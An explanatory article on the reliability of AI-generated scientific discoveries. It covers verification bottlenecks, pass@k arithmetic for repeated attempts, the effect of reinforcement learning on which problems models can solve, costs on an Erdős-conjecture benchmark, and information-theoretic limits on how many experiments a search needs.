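# How reliable AI-generated scientific discoveries are: reasoning, repeated attempts and verification

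## What counts as an attempt, a check and a discovery

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have entered scientific research largely as sources of proposals. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece, can write a proof of a theorem, a hypothesis about a disease, a computer program, or the name of a drug that might work against an illness nobody has tried it on. Each is a candidate, a proposed answer that nobody has yet checked. A model can produce a candidate in minutes, but checking it may take anywhere from less than a second to many years, depending mostly on the field.

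Scientists use the word "discovery" in two senses. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, point out that in drug discovery and materials science the word often means picking out a promising compound, before anyone has shown that it works. In the stricter sense, a discovery is a candidate that has survived testing and that other researchers accept.

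### One candidate, from proposal towards acceptance

In May 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for research, announced that its system Robin had found a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a leading cause of irreversible blindness. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. One of Robin's component programs searched the literature, and Robin used the results to propose that patients might benefit if the cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer at the back of the eye, became better at engulfing debris, a process called phagocytosis. Another component evaluated molecules that might have this effect, and the team tested ten of them in the laboratory.

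People did the physical experiments on cultured cells. Robin analysed the data and picked out Y-27632, a compound that blocks an enzyme called Rho-kinase (ROCK). It also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which showed that the compound increased the activity of the gene for ABCA1, a pump that moves fats out of the cell. This may partly explain the compound's effect. Robin also used the first round's data to propose more drugs. The best performer in the same cell test was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma.

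All of this, including building Robin and submitting a paper, took two and a half months. *Nature* published the work a year after the announcement. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that even then, the researchers noted that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials in people. In related work, *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* reports that ripasudil injections reduced scarring in mice whose retinas had been injured by laser. But that experiment tested the effect on scar tissue, so it does not count as a replication of the cell result.

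Ripasudil has gone through proposal, selection, a test in cells and peer review. FutureHouse calls it a discovery, but by the stricter standard it is a partly checked candidate. Nobody yet knows whether it helps people with dry AMD see.

### Three things that people call attempts

The number of attempts Robin needed depends on what counts as an attempt, because people use the word for quite different kinds of events that require quite different amounts of resources.

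Some attempts happen inside a single chain of reasoning. A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, often many, before it answers. Developers commonly do this by reinforcement learning with verified rewards, in which the model writes many chains, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of chain that passed. Reasoning chains contain false starts. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which sorts the steps of these chains into types, uses the term backtracking for a step that identifies an earlier error or a failed approach and then changes course. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts phrases such as "Wait, that's wrong" as signs of backtracking, but does not count weighing two valid routes. Dropped steps use only computing time, and a person who reads only the final answer never sees them.

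An attempt is one complete try at a problem, and it produces one candidate solution. An LLM's output is partly random, so a user who asks the same question fifty times can get some right answers and some wrong ones. The success rate, usually written *p*, is the probability that a single attempt produces a correct candidate.

The last use of the word is for real-world experiments or trials, such as putting a drug on living cells. These require materials, staff and calendar time, and faster computers do little to shorten them.

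A reasoning model might abandon a dozen approaches, give one answer, and have that answer confirmed in one experiment. It "got there on the first attempt" if an attempt means an answer or an experiment, but not if it means an approach tried along the way. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two ways of using extra computing: repeated sampling, which runs attempts in parallel, and deliberation, which lengthens one attempt. It warns that the returns can differ a great deal between them.

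This matters because reducing one count often increases another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether many short answers could replace one long chain of reasoning on tasks that require a model to carry out a long series of operations without error. The researchers sampled a version of Google's Gemma 3 that answered without reasoning, matching the average amount of text that the reasoning version wrote, and took the majority answer. Voting helped slightly, but the result was still less reliable than a larger model without reasoning, and further still from the version that reasoned at length. On these tasks, then, adding reasoning steps worked better than adding attempts, though the paper notes that sampling and voting have been highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense questions.

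Extra attempts can also make up for a weaker model. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared two models of one family on four sets of programming tasks. The small model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and eight attempts per task, while the large one had 32 billion parameters and a single attempt. The small model solved 77.8% of one set, against 77.9% for the large model, and solved more tasks in each of the other three, with its largest lead at 62.7% to 56.6%. It was also faster. A model with 3 billion parameters and eight attempts still solved fewer tasks than the large one on two of the four sets.

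Robin similarly used computing to reduce laboratory work. Its software did the reading and ranking, so people had only ten drugs to test in the first round.

### Verifiers and their mistakes

Eight attempts help little if nobody can tell which one is right. Galanti and colleagues chose among the programs by running each on a few visible tests, then graded the chosen program on held-out tests. When they had a model write the selection tests, results on one of the four sets were worse, mainly because the tests could not distinguish the correct programs among the attempts from the incorrect ones.

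A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a program, another model, an expert reader or an experiment. Checking a candidate is sometimes easier than producing one, but some checks take more work than others. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes that a checker must search a whole solution to find an error, but need only look at one place to confirm an error that someone has already pointed to.

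How much a verifier's mistakes matter depends on its false positive rate, which is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, and on the base rate, which is the share of submitted candidates that are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct candidate and 5% of the wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts those 100 and 45 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted candidates are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are correct, the same verifier accepts those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, and the share that is correct falls to about 17%.

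*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) gives reason to expect the less favourable case near the edge of knowledge. It presents a mathematical model of AI systems that generate candidates, check them and retrain on whatever passes. In the model, new correct results grow rarer as a system uses up the easy ones, so a false positive rate that was tolerable at the start can become too high.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) argues that agreement among several models is not independent verification. Models can share a mistake, and when they do, more matching answers add no evidence that the first was right.

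### What a check consists of in different fields

A mathematical proof is in principle the easiest kind of candidate to check, since its correctness is a matter of logic. If someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check every step. A computer program is the next easiest. Running it and looking at what it does is quick, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

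Physics has precise laws and lies between mathematics and biology. Cornelio and colleagues describe a system, AI-Descartes, that scores a proposed formula on how far it departs from the measurements and on how far its predictions depart from those of a formula that follows logically from accepted theory. A formula can fit the data well and still score badly against the theory. But natural science has no agreed set of axioms (quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not consistent with each other), so scientists cannot simply apply proof-checking as mathematicians do. In biology, theories are less formal and depend more on context, and people mostly verify results through experiments done by hand.

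Researchers can learn whether a drug works only by testing it in the body over time. People differ, and ethics limits what researchers may do to them. The result is statistical and applies to a population, so one patient's recovery can't show whether the drug works.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes physical verification as slow, partial and in need of interpretation. The ripasudil experiment shows all of this on a small scale. It was partial because it measured phagocytosis in a dish, not eyesight. It also needed interpretation, and the news summary *put the lab in the loop* reports that Robin's analysis found a 1.89-fold increase in phagocytosis from ripasudil, while a follow-up analysis by people found a 1.75-fold increase. The difference mattered little here because both analyses found an increase, but with a weaker effect it could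 have determined whether the drug counted as a hit.

Other researchers also consider more than correctness before they accept a result. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that the difficulty of verification almost disappears where there is an exact test that is easy to run, but that elsewhere people must still judge whether an idea is new and worth pursuing. It reports that machine judgements of which mathematics is interesting differ from human ones.

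### Is checking the bottleneck?

Cornelio and colleagues build their article on these differences. They define verification as validating a hypothesis against scientific knowledge, whether theory or data, and conclude that science may be entering an era in which verification is "the primary bottleneck in scientific discovery". They picture discovery as a funnel. Theory and human effort used to limit how many hypotheses entered it. Generative models have removed that limit, but experts still evaluate hypotheses slowly at the neck, so the number of discoveries need not rise. They propose widening the neck by automating verification where possible.

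The article is a review, and it supports the claim that hypotheses are piling up untested more with cases than with measurements of a backlog. In one case, the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams claimed in 1924 to have confirmed general relativity's prediction that gravity reddens light, but his measurements and assumptions were flawed. Critics used the episode against Einstein for decades, although his theory was right. This faulty check of a correct theory is a good argument for careful verification, but it does not show that untested hypotheses are accumulating.

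*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues on economic grounds that as the cost of one more hypothesis approaches zero, the cost of physically testing it will probably stay the same unless someone invests heavily in laboratories, and the backlog will shift to laboratory testing. The Noahpinion blog post *A golden age of science is coming* is more optimistic. It treats scientists as the most important input and argues that AI removes the limit on their number. The two views are partly compatible, since some of those extra researchers could work on checking.

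A more radical objection is that a good enough reasoner would rarely be wrong and so would need little checking, just as people rarely check the answers of a pocket calculator. If the verifier with the 5% false positive rate is given 1,000 candidates, of which 990 are correct, it accepts an average of 0.5 wrong ones. But the verifier makes little difference here, because 99% of the candidates were correct before the check.

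Cornelio and colleagues consider a milder version of this thought, that reinforcement learning can steer models towards sound answers, and they reject it. The training rewards the final response without examining the steps, and models do reach correct answers through incorrect steps. In some studies, scores improved even when the rewards were random, and the method gives no guarantees. These are fair points about the models of 2025, but the objection can hold without a guarantee if errors are rare and people have grounds for believing that they are rare on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The second condition looks harder to meet than the first.

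The history of astronomy gives some support to both sides. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, the podcaster Dwarkesh recalls that if the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody measured such a shift until 1838. Astronomers had used judgement to reach the right theory well before that decisive test. Dwarkesh also recounts that when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet and calculated its orbit, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. Mercury strayed too, by 43 arcseconds a century, and the same style of inference led to a planet named Vulcan, which does not exist. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Someone who trusts reasoning can reply that a better reasoner would have gone directly from those 43 arcseconds to general relativity,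 and the episode does not rule that out.

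## How better reasoning changes the number of attempts

Better reasoning can reduce the number of attempts needed by raising each attempt's chance of success, p. The reduction for a single problem is simple to calculate if we assume that someone recognises a correct candidate, that p is the same for every attempt, and that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the likelihood of another.

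### The arithmetic of independent attempts

Let E be the average number of attempts up to and including the first correct one. The search always uses at least one attempt. That attempt fails with probability 1 − p, in which case the search starts over and needs E more attempts on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

The probability of at least one success in k attempts, pass@k, comes from the probability of failing every time. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

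pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Setting pass@k to 0.95 and solving for k gives k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number. For small p, this is about 3/p.

A model with p = 0.02 needs 50 attempts on average to get one success, and 149 for a 95% chance of at least one. If better reasoning raises p to 0.2, these fall to 5 and 14. The average is a poor guide to how many attempts to plan for, because 50 attempts at p = 0.02 still leave a 36% chance of no correct result. The saving also depends on the starting point. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 only reduces the average from 1.11 attempts to 1.01.

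Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite number of attempts. They make N attempts at a problem, count the correct ones, C, and work out the probability that k attempts drawn at random from those N include at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

Here "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from N. With one correct answer in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, because five attempts picked at random from the ten include the correct answer half the time. Substituting C/N for p would give 41%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

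### Problems that more attempts do not solve

The formula holds for one problem with one value of p. Researchers usually report results for a whole set of problems, and using the average p in the formula can overstate how many of them repeated attempts will solve. Suppose a model has p = 0.04 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Its average p is 0.02, as in the example above, but 149 attempts per problem solve just under 50% of the set, instead of the 95% the formula gives. More attempts can't raise the share above 50%, because the model never solves the other half.

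Real sets of problems behave somewhat like this. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several sets of mathematics and programming tasks. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of one set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. This is a more than 300-fold increase, but if p had been 0.0002 for every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt result at the time. If p had been 15.9% for every problem, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

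No model in the Pythia family solved any of the competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. These failures can't establish that p is zero on a given problem, but they make a p above about 0.0003 unlikely, because 10,000 attempts would then have had at least a 95% chance of producing a success.

Brown and colleagues found that, for these now long-outdated models, the logarithm of pass@k across a set of problems often follows a power law in k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why this is odd in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any one problem, each further attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so the chance of total failure falls exponentially. Across the set, failure falls far more slowly. Under a power law, once most problems are solved, each doubling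 of attempts cuts the unsolved share by roughly the same factor.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is that the easy problems are solved early, so those left increasingly have a tiny chance p of being solved on any one attempt. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the set, averaging (1 − p)^k over all values of p gives the share still unsolved after k attempts, which is 1/(k + 1). That is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. By comparison, a single problem with p = 0.5 has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. More generally, they prove that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), and, under mild conditions, only then. They checked the pattern with Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average.

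A curve of the right shape doesn't by itself confirm this account. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derives a similar decay from a statistical model based on memorisation, and reports that its predictions match experiments on a simple generative model. But the evidence from individual problems favours the view that a spread of success rates explains at least a large part of the decay.

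Open research problems are often ones that people have already tried many times to solve. If what makes a problem hard for people also makes it hard for models, most open problems will have a low chance of success per attempt (p), and additional attempts help least when p is low. On these problems, a model with better reasoning can be more useful than a worse model run as many times as the budget allows.

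### Attempts that share a mistake

All of a model's attempts come from the same training, so they can share a mistake. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model holds a false belief that ruins every attempt at a problem, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2. The probability that at least one of fourteen attempts succeeds is then 67% instead of 95%, and even a thousand attempts can't raise it above 70%.

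An obvious remedy is to ask a different model. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports an experiment, called the "hypothesis hivemind", that measures how much variety this adds. Twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI each read 102 papers, 50 in materials science and 52 in biology. Ten times per paper, each model proposed one new hypothesis that would extend the work. For comparison, the models also tried to recover each paper's own hypothesis from a summary of its experiments, a task on which they should agree. Together, the two tasks produced 24,480 hypotheses.

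The researchers used another program to turn each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum. In materials science, two new hypotheses from the same model scored 0.72 on average, and two from different companies' models scored 0.64. In biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers scored 0.39 and 0.30, so the measure distinguishes between topics.

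The researchers also calculated the effective number of distinct ideas in a group of ten hypotheses. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, while one from each of ten models amounted to 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. A laboratory that tested all ten hypotheses would in effect be testing three or four ideas. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers counted as only 6.5 and 7.4 distinct ideas in the two fields, so reaching ten was not realistic, but the gain from adding nine models was still small.

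The experiment did not compare the models with human scientists, so it is unclear how worrying this convergence is. Ten scientists who read the same paper might converge as well, particularly if each was asked for a single hypothesis based on a gap in that paper. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences narrows what models propose. Their result is consistent with that explanation, but they did not test it by comparing models before and after such training. Several of the models were also small, and many ran at a low reasoning setting. The models could also be converging on the best idea, but nobody tested the hypotheses.

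### Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

Comparing a model before reinforcement learning (the base model) with the same model afterward is a fairly direct way to see how better reasoning affects pass@k. If the training raises p from zero, the model can solve new problems. If p was already positive, the model only needs fewer attempts on problems the base model could already solve.

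Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that reinforcement learning reduces the number of attempts a model needs. They compared base models with their trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems, as well as on programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. With one attempt, the trained models solved more problems, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics set, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

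A made-up example shows how a base model can overtake a trained one when both get more attempts. The base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Training raises that chance to 20% on 80% of the problems but reduces it to zero on the rest, because the trained model no longer produces the unusual approaches they need. With one attempt, the trained model solves 16% of problems and the base model 2%. With 80 attempts, both solve about 80%. With 149, the base model solves 95%, while the trained model still solves 80%.

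Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose problems many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing uniformly at random would find the right answer within 1,024 guesses 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems from a grade-school set and 5 of 6 from the 2024 AIME, excluding one ambiguous case. The trained model had one for 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. Programming results followed the same pattern, and passing all the tests for a programming problem by guessing is nearly impossible.

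Yue and colleagues tested a version of DAPO, a trained model, and found that its base model eventually overtook it as the number of attempts grew, when only the final answer had to be correct. A reply published within months, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. On that measure, DAPO, with 32 billion parameters, beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

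Part of the disagreement is therefore about how often a base model's rare correct answers come from sound reasoning. The hand check covers only a few dozen problems, and the stricter measure relies on a verifier that can make mistakes when it grades the reasoning. The more relevant measure depends on the field. Mathematicians need the stricter one because a single broken step invalidates a proof, while a chemist can test a proposed molecule in the laboratory and use it if it works, even if the model proposed it for a bad reason.

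Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept much of the earlier finding and explain its mechanism. In a common form of the training, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards within the group. The advantage determines whether training makes that kind of attempt more or less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. With groups of eight, the size Yue and colleagues used in their own training runs, every attempt fails 85% of the time when p = 0.02 and always when p = 0.

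Cai and colleagues tried to get around this. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or not solve at all. They then had a teacher model write worked solutions to ten problems of each kind, trained the model on those solutions, and applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, it raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

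This shows that training can enable a model to solve new problems, but the solutions came partly from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that a smaller model solved more problems, even at large k, after it trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. With ordinary reinforcement learning on models of this size, the set of solvable problems stayed about the same or shrank, and it grew when training added outside information. However, Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the set without outside information.

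A more recent experiment found that changing a small share of the tokens a model writes can produce most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and at each step an LLM gives every possible next token a probability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 4 billion parameters and 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened for about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Only forcing the base model to start with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, raised pass@1 to 13.2%.

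The mixture also lost less variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model, although it requires running two models at every step. The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning with a push in the right direction at a few points. That favours the view that this kind of training mainly changes which approaches a model takes, rather than giving it new abilities. It is less clear that the distinction matters to someone who wants a solution. As Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. Training that raises p from one in a billion to one in a hundred creates no new ability in that strict sense, but it makes the problem solvable for anyone with a finite budget.

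All of these experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers. The largest companies train bigger models for longer, and the results above don't settle whether that training widens the set of problems their models can solve.

### Counting in tokens and dollars

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's 6,504. Divided by the success rates, that is about 32,500 tokens per correct answer for the base model and 33,700 for the trained one. Training roughly halved the number of attempts per correct answer but left the amount of text about the same. After training, the model did much of its searching within each attempt instead of across attempts, writing "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

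Needing fewer attempts still lowers the total cost if somebody has to check each candidate. If generating a candidate costs g, checking it costs c, and a candidate is correct with probability p, the average cost of one correct candidate is (g + c)/p. When better reasoning doubles both g and p, the generation cost per correct candidate stays the same and the checking cost halves. The longer reasoning in this experiment therefore saved nothing per correct answer if checking was free, but it would have nearly halved the cost if an expert had to spend a day on each candidate.

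Several attempts with a weaker model can also solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a stronger model. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80. A single attempt per problem solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software tests checked the candidates automatically, so five were no harder to check than one.

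Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts can therefore make one look better simply because it writes more. Some tests now fix the size of each attempt as well as the number. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on unsolved mathematics problems in which each model gets four attempts per problem, each with a budget of one million output tokens.

### The same budget for every model

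Most public evidence about AI and open problems does not allow any of these calculations. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) complain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce successes but rarely disclose how many problems they tried, how many times they tried them, or at what cost. Their benchmark for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, fixes those quantities in advance.

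The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers.

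A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending at an older model's rates, and attempts that ran to the budget limit actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed a third success, which had cost $405.

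Two successes are few to base a comparison on. If two successes fell at random among the 340 attempts by all five models, both would land among Astra's 68 about 4% of the time. Epoch AI's further attempts with Astra are more informative about its success rates, though they varied in budget and set-up and do not count towards the score. Astra resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
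|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra's disproof shows that no fixed fraction works.

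Astra also made between two and five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. Across the 61 conjectures that it tried more than once, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If its success rate had been 7% on every problem, the chance of six successes in six attempts on problem 74 would have been about one in seven million. Its success rates vary widely from problem to problem, as in the older studies of repeated sampling. Astra succeeds nearly every time on a few of these problems, and rarely or never on most.

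Three failures are weak evidence about any single problem, since a model with p = 0.6 would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The combined results are more informative. If Astra had p = 0.02 on each of the 56 conjectures, the chance of 172 failures in 172 attempts would be about 3%, so its average success rate at these budgets is probably below 2%. Even at p = 0.02, a 95% chance of at least one success on a conjecture would take 149 attempts, which would cost nearly $45,000 at $300 each.

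Some successful attempts at the same problem used essentially the same argument. After what they call a superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three, and the two disproofs of problem 1 contain essentially one.

Costs rose quickly once the easier problems were solved. The benchmark run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolved conjecture. All attempts together cost more than $220,000 for five conjectures, or about $44,000 each. Some of that money probably paid for writing Lean rather than finding arguments. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model may have found a correct argument for one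 of the unsolved conjectures but reached the spending limit while formalising it. The test would count that as a failure, so it may understate the models' mathematical ability.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. At least some of the conjectures on which Astra had failed repeatedly must therefore have had a success rate above zero with another system or a larger budget. A list of solved problems doesn't show whether a model reasoned better or made more attempts.

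## Why some information can come only from tests

In the calculations so far, each check accepts or rejects one candidate. A well-designed experiment can do more, because one result may rule out hundreds of hypotheses. Better reasoning helps to find such experiments, but it can't remove the need for experiments unless the missing information is already available elsewhere.

### The minimum number of tests

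Suppose exactly one of N hypotheses is true, all N are equally likely, and each test gives a yes or a no. There are 2^k possible sequences of results from k tests. Identifying the true hypothesis every time requires a different sequence for each hypothesis, so 2^k must be at least N, and k must be at least log2 N. A strategy that finishes early on some hypotheses takes longer on others, and the average number of tests can't fall below log2 N either.

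With N = 1,024 hypotheses, a researcher who tests one at a time needs about 512 tests on average. A researcher who can always find a test that splits the remaining hypotheses in half needs 10, because 2^10 = 1,024. No reasoner can average fewer than 10 tests without another source of information.

Whether a single test can rule out half the candidates depends on the subject. A chemist with 1,024 unrelated molecules may have no experiment that covers 512 of them at once. Even with perfect reasoning, the chemist would then need about 512 tests on average, or fewer if prior knowledge narrows the search.

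Real experiments also give wrong answers. A bit is the information in one reliable answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

For e = 0.1, H(e) is 0.469, so each answer carries 0.531 bits, and 10 bits take about 19 tests. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) compares this kind of search to receiving the right hypothesis's number, which is log2 N binary digits long, over an unreliable communication line. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that, for large N, no method of searching an ordered list can use substantially fewer tests on average.

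Nineteen tests provide enough information on average, but being confident of the answer takes more. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) describes a method that keeps a weight for every hypothesis and adjusts all the weights after each answer, so later answers can correct an early mistake. For a search along an ordered list in which each answer is "higher", "lower" or "found", the average number of tests is at most (log2 N + log2(1/δ) + 1)/(1 − H(e)), where δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with the wrong hypothesis. With 1,024 hypotheses, e = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 29 tests. The more obvious approach of asking each of the ten halving questions three times and taking the majority answer uses 30 tests and gets all ten right only 75% of the time.

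### What an experiment is worth

Most experiments don't split the hypotheses neatly in half, so researchers need a way to compare them. The usual measure starts from entropy, which is the sum of q log2(1/q) over all the hypotheses, where q is the probability of each. It is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and zero when one hypothesis is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result, with each possible result weighted by its probability:

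expected information gain = H(now) − average of H(after the result)

*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with using information theory in this way to compare experiments in 1956. In the example above, a noiseless halving test has an expected gain of 1 bit. Testing just one of the 1,024 hypotheses has an expected gain of about 0.011 bits, because the answer will almost certainly be no. If all the hypotheses predict the same result, the gain is zero, even if the experiment is expensive.

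*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure for choosing experiments. Researchers give each hypothesis a probability and work out how likely each result would be under each hypothesis. They then run the experiment with the largest expected gain in information, update the probabilities, and choose again. This usually works better than fixing all the experiments in advance, although the calculations can be very demanding.

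Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, give a simple example of a well-chosen test. They put LLMs in simulated rooms where one law of physics differs from ours. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was flipping its own colour. Colliding the same two balls a third time would not have shown which, since both explanations predict the same result. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls instead. Swapping would leave both red, and flipping would turn both blue. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

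Reasoning from what people already know can also reduce the number of tests needed, even before the first experiment. Suppose that old data give one of the 1,024 hypotheses a probability of one half and leave the others equally likely. Testing that hypothesis first ends the search half the time and otherwise leaves about ten more tests to run, so the average is about 6 tests instead of 10. If the old data were misleading, the researcher has lost one test. Similarly, in *PhysGym* (2025), a set of simulated physics problems, LLMs generally succeeded more often when they had more background knowledge, and ran more experiments when they had less.

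This saving depends on experiments that other people had to do earlier, but it can be very large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, points out in *Einstein's Speed* that a scientist may find a strong mathematical regularity in past experimental results before anyone has confirmed a new prediction from it.

### Language models as experimenters

Current models are not very good at this. Yang and colleagues let 12 of them explore 14 rooms with altered physics, and one with ordinary physics, for up to 100 turns each. They did not tell the models that anything was unusual. A run counted as a discovery if another LLM judged that the report described the law correctly and that the recorded experiments supported all the report's claims. Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none.

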